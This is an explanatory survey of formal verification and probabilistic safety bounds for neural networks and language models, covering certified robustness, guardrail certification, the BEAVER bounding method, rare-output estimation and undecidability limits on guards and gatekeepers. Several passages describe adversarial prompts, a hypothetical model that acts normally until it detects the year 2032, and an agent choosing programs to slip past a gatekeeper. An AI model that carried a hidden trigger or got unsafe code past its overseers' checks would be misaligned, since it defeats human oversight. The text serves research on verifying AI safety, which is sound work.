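Verification works best when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. ACAS Xu has five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, so engineers can write down which situations call for which advice. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 benchmark problems about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The simulation uses a small network to model the physics of flight, so a proof applies to a real quadrotor only as far as that model is accurate.

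Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Kaulen trained image classifiers this way for one of the benchmarks. One of them, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, labelled 84% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for 66% of the images when every pixel changes by up to two of its 255 steps of brightness. Another network of the same design, used for changes of up to eight steps, labelled 57% of test images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

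### Randomised smoothing

Bounds computed layer by layer get looser as networks get deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs and accepting a small chance of error. To classify an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer to the original image.

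A small change to the image can't greatly change the vote, because the noisy copies of the old image and those of the new one largely overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of noisy copies get the winning answer, with p above a half, then no change shorter than

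R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input.

The software can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample, so the rule of three applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies, R rises to about 4.0σ, so a hundred times more computing increases the radius by less than half.

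The radius is also small when the change is spread over a whole image. With σ at a quarter of the brightness scale, 1,000 unanimous copies give R = 0.69. An image for VGGNet16 has 150,528 values, so a change of that length spread evenly over them moves each by 0.0018 of the scale, which is less than half a step of brightness. A change of the same length to a single value could move it more than two-thirds of the way from black to white.

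Kezins and colleagues note that smoothing scales to large transformers but requires developers to retrain the classifier on noisy inputs. Adding more noise widens the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The method also requires adding noise to the inputs, which is simple for pixels but awkward for words.

### From stable answers to harmless ones

Most of the properties in the competition have the form "small changes to this input do not change the answer". Proving such a property is a useful defence against an attacker who alters an image imperceptibly. It falls far short of showing that an assistant does no harm, for several reasons that better verifiers would not remove.

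A network can satisfy the property with a wrong answer if the specification treats the network's own answer as correct. For example, a network that labels a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign satisfies the property for that image if it gives the same label however the pixels change. The property is also local, so each photograph needs its own proof.

Text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness. Adding "not" to an email can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The sentence-classifier benchmark is an attempt to handle this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of sentences. Its designers took sentences such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, generated paraphrases, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around each group. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier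 gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. The classifier does mislabel these points, but they may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A successful proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that computes the embeddings, which might put an unusual paraphrase outside the box.

The hardest part is specifying the property P. If the charity's agent replies "14 Mill Lane", the answer is harmless if the donor who lives there asked which address is on file, but a leak if a stranger asked. No test of the output alone can distinguish the two cases. The specification would have to include who is asking and what they are entitled to know. For a general assistant, it would have to do the same for medical advice, computer code and everything else people request.

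### A certificate for a harm filter

Kezins and colleagues tried to make proofs more relevant to harm by verifying guardrail classifiers, which read a prompt and block it if it looks harmful. Companies usually test these classifiers only by red-teaming, in which people attack them.

A filter of this kind has two parts. A transformer turns the prompt into a list of numbers, x. A last step then computes a score between 0 and 1 from a weighted sum:

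score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that always rises as the sum rises. This σ is unrelated to the one in randomised smoothing. The filter blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers proved statements only about the last step. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through the transformer, collected the resulting lists of numbers and drew a box around them, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. They wanted to prove that every point in the box scores above the threshold. Because the sigmoid always rises, the point with the lowest weighted sum has the lowest score. That point is the corner at the lower end of the box for each number with a positive weight and at the upper end for each number with a negative weight. If this corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

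For example, let the weights be 2 and −1 and b be 0, and let x₁ run from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60, so the score stays above a threshold of 0.5 throughout the box. This is interval arithmetic again, but here it is exact because each number enters the sum only once, so the worst cases can all occur together. The calculation takes one pass through the numbers, even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

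The researchers trained three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. None passed. Every arrangement of boxes they tried, whether one large box or several small ones, contained points the filter would let through.

This result is correct but adds little to ordinary testing. Some of the 10,000 toxic prompts that defined the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A box that contains a missed prompt can't pass, and running the filter on the same prompts would have revealed the misses without any proof. The method also can't turn a failing point back into text, so it doesn't give developers new examples to fix.

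The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the toxic prompts and calculated what share of the fitted curve lies above the threshold. The table compares this share with the filters' results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

| Filter | Toxic prompts caught in the test | Test accuracy | Certified share of the fitted curve |
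| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 80% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 98.5% | 80% |
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 90% | 55% |

The filter with the lowest test accuracy has the highest certified share. Kezins and colleagues see this as evidence that testing misses structural weaknesses. It could equally mean that the curves fit badly, particularly for Llama, which required a simplified curve that ignores how the numbers vary together. The certified share is exact for the fitted curve, but it isn't a sound bound for real prompts and, unlike a statistical bound, has no confidence level.

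Lowering the threshold raises BERT's share from 55% to 100%, but the filter then also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

For a guarantee about toxic prompts, developers would need to prove both that every toxic prompt lands inside the region and that every point in the region gets a high score. The corner argument proves the second claim. The first depends on the whole transformer and on what counts as toxic, and the evidence suggests that it can't be assumed. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held out when drawing it. They state that their certificates cover only the last step and only the kinds of harm in their examples.

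### Shorter proofs through understanding

Noticing that only the sign of x1 − x2 mattered made the two-input network easy to analyse, because it reduced infinitely many inputs to two cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) explored whether the same approach works for a transformer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure a network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity.

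Researchers trained very small transformers to pick out the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by trying them all. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. The researchers looked inside the model and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. A proof based on this mechanism only has to bound how much attention to smaller numbers can affect the output, so it covers many lists at once.

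Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs, using models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. This offers a way to measure how good an explanation is, since a wrong or vague one won't support a short proof of a tight bound.

They also identified the main obstacle, which is that a trained network never follows its mechanism exactly. Small deviations remain in the weights, with no pattern that anyone can describe, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction together. This assumption makes the bound loose, as it did for interval arithmetic on the two-input network, and the looseness compounds as a network gets deeper.

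Later work extended the method to other small models but did not overcome this obstacle. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation led to a proof that was about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations, which researchers had found convincing, gave no useful bound. This supports using proofs to check explanations, but a threefold saving on a toy network doesn't suggest a way to prove guarantees for large ones.

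Developers of large models have meanwhile moved away from seeking the complete explanations that such proofs would need. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how its models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

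Neither team has shown that a complete account is impossible, and some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that an influential early image model looked tangled mainly because of faults in its design and in the tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

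Even if Cammarata is right, proofs would not follow immediately. A partial explanation is enough to raise an alarm or trace the cause of an incident, which is why Anthropic's change of direction makes sense for monitoring. But a proof has to put a limit on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Knowing that a neuron responds to legal language doesn't show how large its output can become on text nobody has seen.

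### The case for formal methods

*Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this work is still worth doing because benchmarks and the search for bugs cannot explain when, why or how models fail, and formal methods offer a stronger basis for trust. It proposes using formal methods to prove that a trained model has a safety property, to steer training towards such properties, and to produce reliable explanations of what a model does.

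All three uses exist on a small scale. α,β-CROWN proves properties of trained networks, Kaulen's image classifiers were trained with verification in mind, and compact proofs test explanations of how a network works. The argument is convincing for a collision-avoidance network, where 47 of the 186 properties were false and a verifier produced an exact counterexample for each. It is weaker as a claim about the foundation of safe AI in general, because nobody can yet state exactly the properties people most want from a language model.

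*Singapore Consensus 2026* makes the more cautious judgement that strong assurances about frontier systems are still out of reach. The competition results support this, as does the filter study, which could prove things about an 8-billion-parameter model only by leaving out nearly all of it. The two positions are compatible if one describes a research programme and the other describes what a developer can rely on today.

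Developers who want to use verification now can realistically apply it to small networks with a narrow job. One suggestion, from the sentence-classifier benchmark paper, is to put a verified classifier in front of a larger language system to screen its inputs. The charity could do this for emails that ask whether the sender is talking to a machine. It would have a proof for each box of paraphrases that passed, but would still need ordinary tests to measure how many real emails fall inside those boxes.

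## Bounds on what a language model will say

A verifier that covers a whole set of inputs has to bound everything a network might compute on them, and for large language models those bounds become too loose to use. It is easier to work out how likely the model's reply to one exact prompt is to pass a particular check. The network then has a single known input at each step, so software can run it and read off the probability of every possible next token. The difficulty is that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.

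*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, first posted December 2025, since revised) describes a program of the same name that takes a model, a prompt and a checker. For short replies, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's reply will pass the checker. The checker can be any program that reads a finished reply and always gives the same verdict on the same text.

### A small tree of replies

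Suppose a stranger asks the charity's agent whether a Mr Hughes is a donor, and the checker fails any reply that contains the word "yes". The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.70, "Yes" with probability 0.25, or something else with probability 0.05. The reply then ends with probability 0.9 after "Sorry" and 0.8 after "Yes".

BEAVER stores the possible replies as a tree. Each branch is the beginning of a reply, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER keeps a list of the branches it has not yet extended or checked, and always takes the most probable one next. If that branch is a complete reply, the checker tests it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once and splits the branch into one new branch for each possible next token.

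| Step | Most probable open branch | Result | Model calls so far | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Empty reply (1.00) | Splits into "Sorry" (0.70), "Yes" (0.25) and others (0.05) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" (0.70) | Ends (0.63) or continues (0.07) | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", ended (0.63) | Passes | 2 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 4 | "Yes" (0.25) | Ends (0.20) or continues (0.05) | 3 | 0.63 to 1 |
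| 5 | "Yes", ended (0.20) | Fails | 3 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. The gap between the bounds, 0.17, is the total probability of the branches still open (0.07 + 0.05 + 0.05).

This checker allows a shortcut. A reply that starts with "Yes" contains "yes" however it continues, so BEAVER can mark the whole branch as failing at once, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 after only two model calls. The shortcut is valid only if later text can never undo a failure.

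### Why the search can stop at any time

Every possible reply either has a verdict or belongs to exactly one open branch. The lower bound counts open branches as failures and the upper bound counts them as passes, so the true probability of a pass lies between the two. Splitting a branch changes neither bound, because the new branches have the same total probability as the old one. A verdict on a branch moves one of the bounds inwards. A user who stops early therefore gets a wide range that still contains the true probability.

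The argument holds only if the model eventually finishes its replies, which a cap on their length ensures. To save memory, BEAVER drops the least likely tokens, but it counts their probability as possible passes, so the range remains valid.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable branch first is the fastest way to settle every branch above a chosen probability, called the tolerance. Any method must extend all of those branches, and BEAVER extends no others. The gap between the upper and lower bounds can still be wide, because many improbable branches can add up to a lot of probability. When the researchers lowered the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% for one model writing code, BEAVER needed 28 times as many model calls, and the average gap shrank only from 0.39 to 0.15.

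### What BEAVER certified

The researchers tested five models with public weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they used 300 prompts that combined a request with an adversarial context, meaning instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

- In the privacy task, the model sees five people's email addresses and has to supply a sixth. It fails if the reply contains any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron company's published emails.
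- In the code task, it continues a C or C++ program from just before a line known to be insecure. A program that searches for dangerous patterns judges the result.
- In the toxicity task, it completes a provocative sentence, and fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of the reply a score of 0.5 or more.

A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on passing is below 90%, and as safe if the lower bound is at least 90%. The table adds up the results for the five models, so each task has 1,500 verdicts.

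| Task | Longest reply | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided | Time per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 133 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 123 seconds |

The times are averages with 32 prompts running at once. Two Qwen3 models account for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts on toxicity.

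The BEAVER paper compares its verifier with one that draws replies at random and adds each new one to the passing or failing total. Random sampling is also sound, but it must generate a full reply every time, and repeats add no information. With the same maximum number of model calls, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy, the verdicts were nearly the same, but random sampling needed 13 times as many calls.

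These are sound bounds on the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter model, which no verifier discussed so far could provide. But the standard for "safe" is loose, since a safe prompt may still produce a bad reply one time in ten. If the charity wanted proof of fewer than one leak in 5,000 replies, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.02% of the probability undecided. The tokens it dropped to save memory averaged 0.15% of the probability on privacy and about 2% on the other two tasks, so the charity would need different settings and more computation.

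The results also depend on how the software draws tokens. The main experiments used the model's raw probabilities, while many deployed systems favour more likely tokens. When the researchers verified a setting that does this for the smallest model, undecided code prompts fell from 144 to 9 and safe ones rose from 53 to 189. A company that runs its own model can verify the setting it uses, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different one.

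Rounding affects these proofs, as it does proofs for classifiers. Two runs of the same verification gave different verdicts on three to six of 300 prompts because the server calculated slightly different probabilities each time. A verdict close to the 90% threshold is therefore less reliable.

### The checker's own mistakes

BEAVER limits the probability that an output fails a check, which can differ from the probability of a leak. For example, a check for the word "yes" would miss "He gave £5,000 last year", which confirms that Mr Hughes is a donor. If the checker catches only half of leaks, a proven limit of 1% on failed checks allows a 2% chance of a leak. The 2% isn't a sound bound, because only ordinary testing can show that the checker catches half.

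The results also depend on the checker's cutoff. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts certified as risky for one Llama model from 243 to 201.

Wadhwa and colleagues answer that ordinary benchmarks use the same checkers, so a bad checker undermines them just as much. The comparison is fair, but people can correct a benchmark more easily, because they can reread 300 test transcripts in a few days, while BEAVER's tree for a single code prompt had about 5,000 branches on average.

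### Long replies and tools

Suppose every reply is 1,000 tokens long and the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The model is then quite predictable at each step, but its most likely whole reply has a probability of only 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46. If the checker needs to see finished replies, even a billion model calls would account for less than 10^−36 of the total probability. At the 0.1% tolerance used for code, BEAVER would stop after 66 tokens without completing a reply, and its bounds on the chance of passing would be 0 and 1. If replies were capped at 32 tokens, the most likely one would have a probability of 3.4%.

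Long replies are a bigger obstacle to proving a model safe than to proving it unsafe. BEAVER can count a failure as soon as a reply goes wrong in a way that nothing later can repair, but it can count a pass only when the reply ends. In the experiments, the program treated a reply as finished when it reached the 32-token cap, so a "safe" verdict covers at most that length, perhaps two dozen words.

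Even short replies can spread their probability over too many wordings for BEAVER to certify. The researchers sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten toxicity prompts from a model that reasons before it answers, then bounded the answer that would follow each chain. The model decided to refuse in 301 of the 500 chains, but BEAVER could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe. This is because a refusal can be phrased in many ways, and most of them had a probability below the tolerance.

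When applied to code, the same approach showed that reading a model's reasoning can be misleading. For 49% of the reasoning chains whose draft code passed the check, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line and the final answer added it, so the answer completed the draft rather than contradicting it.

Agents that use tools are also harder to bound, because the web pages and emails they read come from outside, and the language model gives no probability for what those will contain. BEAVER could bound an agent's next action given everything it has read so far, and many tool requests are short enough for this. Bounding a whole job would also require a model of how websites and donors respond.

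For a system in use, it is usually simpler to run the checker on the one reply or action the model produces. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore aim their method at developers deciding whether to release a model, especially one with public weights, because its users can remove any filter.

### Lower bounds on harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful replies. The total probability of the harmful replies they find is a sound lower bound on the chance of harm. BEAVER calls this method the closest to its own and criticises it for bounding violations from one side only. The criticism is accurate, because the method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe.

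The search uses the model's internal activity as a guide. The researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, average the activity for each group and take the difference as a "harmful direction". They then extend the branches whose activity points most strongly in that direction, giving more weight to probable ones. A poor guide wastes computation but can't make the bound wrong, because the method counts only replies that the checker has judged harmful. The method requires that a reply with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. It therefore couldn't be used to check whether code compiles, because code that fails to compile may do so once an unfinished line is completed.

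In four experiments, each with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, random sampling found no harmful replies. Except in two settings where it also found none, the guided search proved lower bounds on the chance of a harmful reply, ranging from about 10^−34 to 10^−6. A bound of 10^−34 has no practical importance, but at one in a million, a billion users sending the same prompt would get about a thousand harmful replies. For the prompt with the highest bound, the two methods together put the chance of a harmful reply between one in a million and one in ten. The upper figure comes from sampling, so it holds only with a stated confidence.

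Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of the one-sided guided search on 50 prompts per task with two models. It certified 12 code prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER. For toxicity, it certified 6 and 20 prompts, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. The comparison favours BEAVER because it measures only whether the probability of harm exceeds one in ten. BEAVER stops at its tolerance, so it would never follow an opening token with a probability of one in a million, but the guided search can. A developer who wants to know whether a model could ever give a certain answer may therefore learn more from the guided search.

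### From one prompt to many

Angell and colleagues found that a model's risk can be sensitive to changes in its input, so a bound for one prompt doesn't carry over to the same request worded differently.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine their bounds with statistics to cover more than one prompt. They drew each task's 300 prompts at random from a large set, so the number certified risky gives a confidence interval for the risky share of the whole set. For privacy, they found with 95% confidence for each model that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky, meaning the model would give out a listed address more than 10% of the time. They count undecided prompts as not risky, which can only understate the true share.

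The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all tasks, but its results support it only for privacy. The figure that holds for every model is 27% on code and 14% on toxicity, although one model's figure on toxicity is 90%. The prompts are also artificial. For privacy, a program generated all 10,000 from 50 requests, one cover story and 20 optional sentences that add pressure.

Statistics help much less when the aim is to prove safety. Suppose the charity draws 300 real emails, and BEAVER proves for each one that the chance of a leak is at most 0.1%. These proofs cover only the emails drawn. By the rule of three, up to 1% of all emails might still lack such a bound, and the agent might leak every time it answers one of those. The charity could therefore claim an overall leak rate of at most about 1.1%, while 300 ordinary tests without a leak would have given it a bound of 1%. The proofs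 do make a clean result harder to get by luck, since an email that causes a leak 5% of the time would usually pass a single ordinary test.

### Estimates from inside the model

Before anyone computed bounds of this kind, researchers tried to estimate how often a model would produce a rare output across a population of prompts. Unlike a sound bound, an estimate may be above or below the true frequency.

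*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a model given random strings of tokens will pick a particular token as its top choice for what comes next. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, and the chosen tokens came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each method only 65,536.

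Importance sampling, used here to search for inputs that trigger the rare output, did best. The alternative splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way, so 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is biased if the parts aren't independent.

These scores make the methods look better than they are. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, the most dangerous estimate possible. The independence method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which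 reaches rare internal states in stages, had less bias on the same small models. They still recommend the method that overestimates to anyone for whom a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm.

Importance sampling did best, but it fails where nobody can find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that no feasible search can find an input for a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a more worrying case, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

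The two researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has since made this its main programme. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that every network has a short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computing time. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10^−18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples. The reduction in samples depends on the conditions being independent, as it did for the charity's two mail filters.

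ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success, for simple layered networks with random weights. The algorithm tracks an approximate distribution of values through the layers without running the network on any input. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and it could estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. The method relies on the weights being random, so it doesn't yet work for trained networks.

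In *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post, ARC's executive director acknowledges that nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve simple random maths problems. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network.

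## What mathematics rules out

Proofs about neural networks and bounds on their replies fail on large models mostly because they need too much computing. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Several recent papers use undecidability to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, but the strength of each argument depends on its assumptions.

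### The halting problem

A running program either stops eventually or goes on for ever. The halting problem is to work out which it will do, given its code and input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

Suppose somebody had written a procedure, Halts(p, x), that always finishes and always predicts correctly whether program p stops on input x. A programmer could then use it to write another program, called Contrary:

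1. Contrary takes the code of a program p as its input.
2. It computes Halts(p, p), which predicts what p does when it receives its own code.
3. If the prediction is that p stops, Contrary enters an endless loop. If the prediction is that p runs for ever, Contrary stops.

If a program called Halts could always predict whether a given program, run on a given input, would stop or loop forever, then another program, Contrary, could use it. Contrary would take any program's code, use Halts to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and then do the opposite. When Contrary runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so the prediction is wrong and Halts can't exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. The result covers every method a computer could carry out, including the judgement of a very capable AI, because an AI system is also a program.

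The difficulty doesn't come only from programs that examine themselves, as Contrary does. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the same result, based on the fact that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

### From halting to harm

Suppose the charity wants a procedure that reads any program and decides whether it would ever email out the donors' bank details. For any program T and input I, we can write a wrapper that runs T on I without giving T access to email, then emails the bank details if T stops. The wrapper leaks the details exactly when T stops on I. The charity's procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so it cannot exist.

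This kind of argument is called a reduction. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses it with "harm humans" in place of the email. The central step is sound because T runs in isolation and can't do the harm itself.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. To prove it, we pick a program q that has the property and write a wrapper that runs T on I and then behaves like q. If T never stops, the wrapper does nothing. Assuming that a program which does nothing lacks the property, the wrapper has it exactly when T stops. (If such a program has the property, we pick a q that lacks it.) Properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, are still easy to check.

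Even short, readable programs can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

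Running a program can prove it unsafe but can't, in general, prove it safe. For secrecy, Pérez-Acle proves that running the program can't always confirm either one. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one report is shorter than the other so far, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may just be writing that report more slowly.

### Filters on what a model writes

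Amer and colleagues apply these ideas to guardrails that screen a language model's outputs. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. They assume that, for every finite text, there is some prompt and seed with which the model produces it.

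Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if some procedure can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If there is such a procedure, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if there is an exact guard, we can use it to decide whether a text w is forbidden. We search through prompts and seeds until the model produces w, which must happen eventually, and then run the guard on that prompt and w.

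For an undecidable policy, every guard must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a table could list the corrections, and the guard and table together would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

Whether an exact filter can exist depends on the policy. One exists for a list of banned phrases, because that policy is decidable. A ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable by Rice's theorem, and a ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable by a related theorem of Kurt Gödel. Amer and colleagues also cover messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they assume a reader who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, and they point out that the result isn't a theorem about persuading people.

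The theorem shows that errors exist but not how often they occur, and even infinitely many mistakes can be extremely rare. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of texts accounts for all but one in a million of the model's outputs. A guard that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs.

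Applying the rule to actions instead of text can also remove the problem. A monitor can stop each program at the moment it tries to email the bank details, even though no filter can tell from the code of every program whether it will. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and block every action.

### Gatekeepers for programs that agents write

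Pérez-Acle considers an agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. Under the theorem's assumptions, no gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The theorem assumes that the agent can write any program, with no limit on running time or memory, that the rules concern visible behaviour, and that each approval must rest on evidence that software can check in a finite time.

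The proof constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's safety, and does something forbidden if it finds any. The program would therefore be unsafe if the gatekeeper approved it. A gatekeeper that never approves unsafe programs never approves this one, so the program searches forever and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking code. Adding it to the approved list doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another safe program that the gatekeeper cannot approve.

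A gatekeeper can find out what a program does within a time limit by running it in isolation for that long. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. Pérez-Acle built a program like this for each of eight gatekeepers. Only the gatekeeper that simulated its program for the full time classified it correctly.

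Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and excluded those whose status could not be settled. About 1.6% of the rest were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps was enough to expose them all. Simple tests may therefore work well for a gatekeeper that checks honest agents, but an agent trying to get an unsafe program past it can choose the rare programs that random sampling misses.

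### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to programs that modify themselves. AGI here means a system that can compute anything computable and change its own code without restriction. A rule Φ turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The theorem assumes that:

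- what the new version does depends only on what the old one did, not on how its code was written
- a program that does nothing counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too
- at least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether it keeps its status as safe or unsafe after the change. Rice's theorem applies because keeping that status is a property of what the program does, and some programs have this property while others don't.

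Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no procedure can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe, and that only systems that have stopped changing can be certified. This doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so we can always tell that a program known to be safe won't remain safe, and the undecidable question is whether it was safe before the change.

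The conclusion holds for some other kinds of change. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and its next version treats input 0 the way the old one treated input 1. Knowing that the old version was safe doesn't help predict whether the new one is. Whether a certificate remains valid therefore depends on which changes are possible, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a small fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem.

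Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising an AI with a second AI can't solve the problem, because the second would have to be as general as the first and would need its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to a supervisor that has to predict everything the system might do, but one that only checks a proof supplied by the system, or blocks actions on a list, can be a much simpler program.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that must accept a proposed new version exactly when it is an improvement. It constructs a version that runs the gate on itself, and is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. The gate can avoid accepting bad versions by rejecting everything it can't prove to be an improvement, but then it also rejects some good ones.

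### Finite machines

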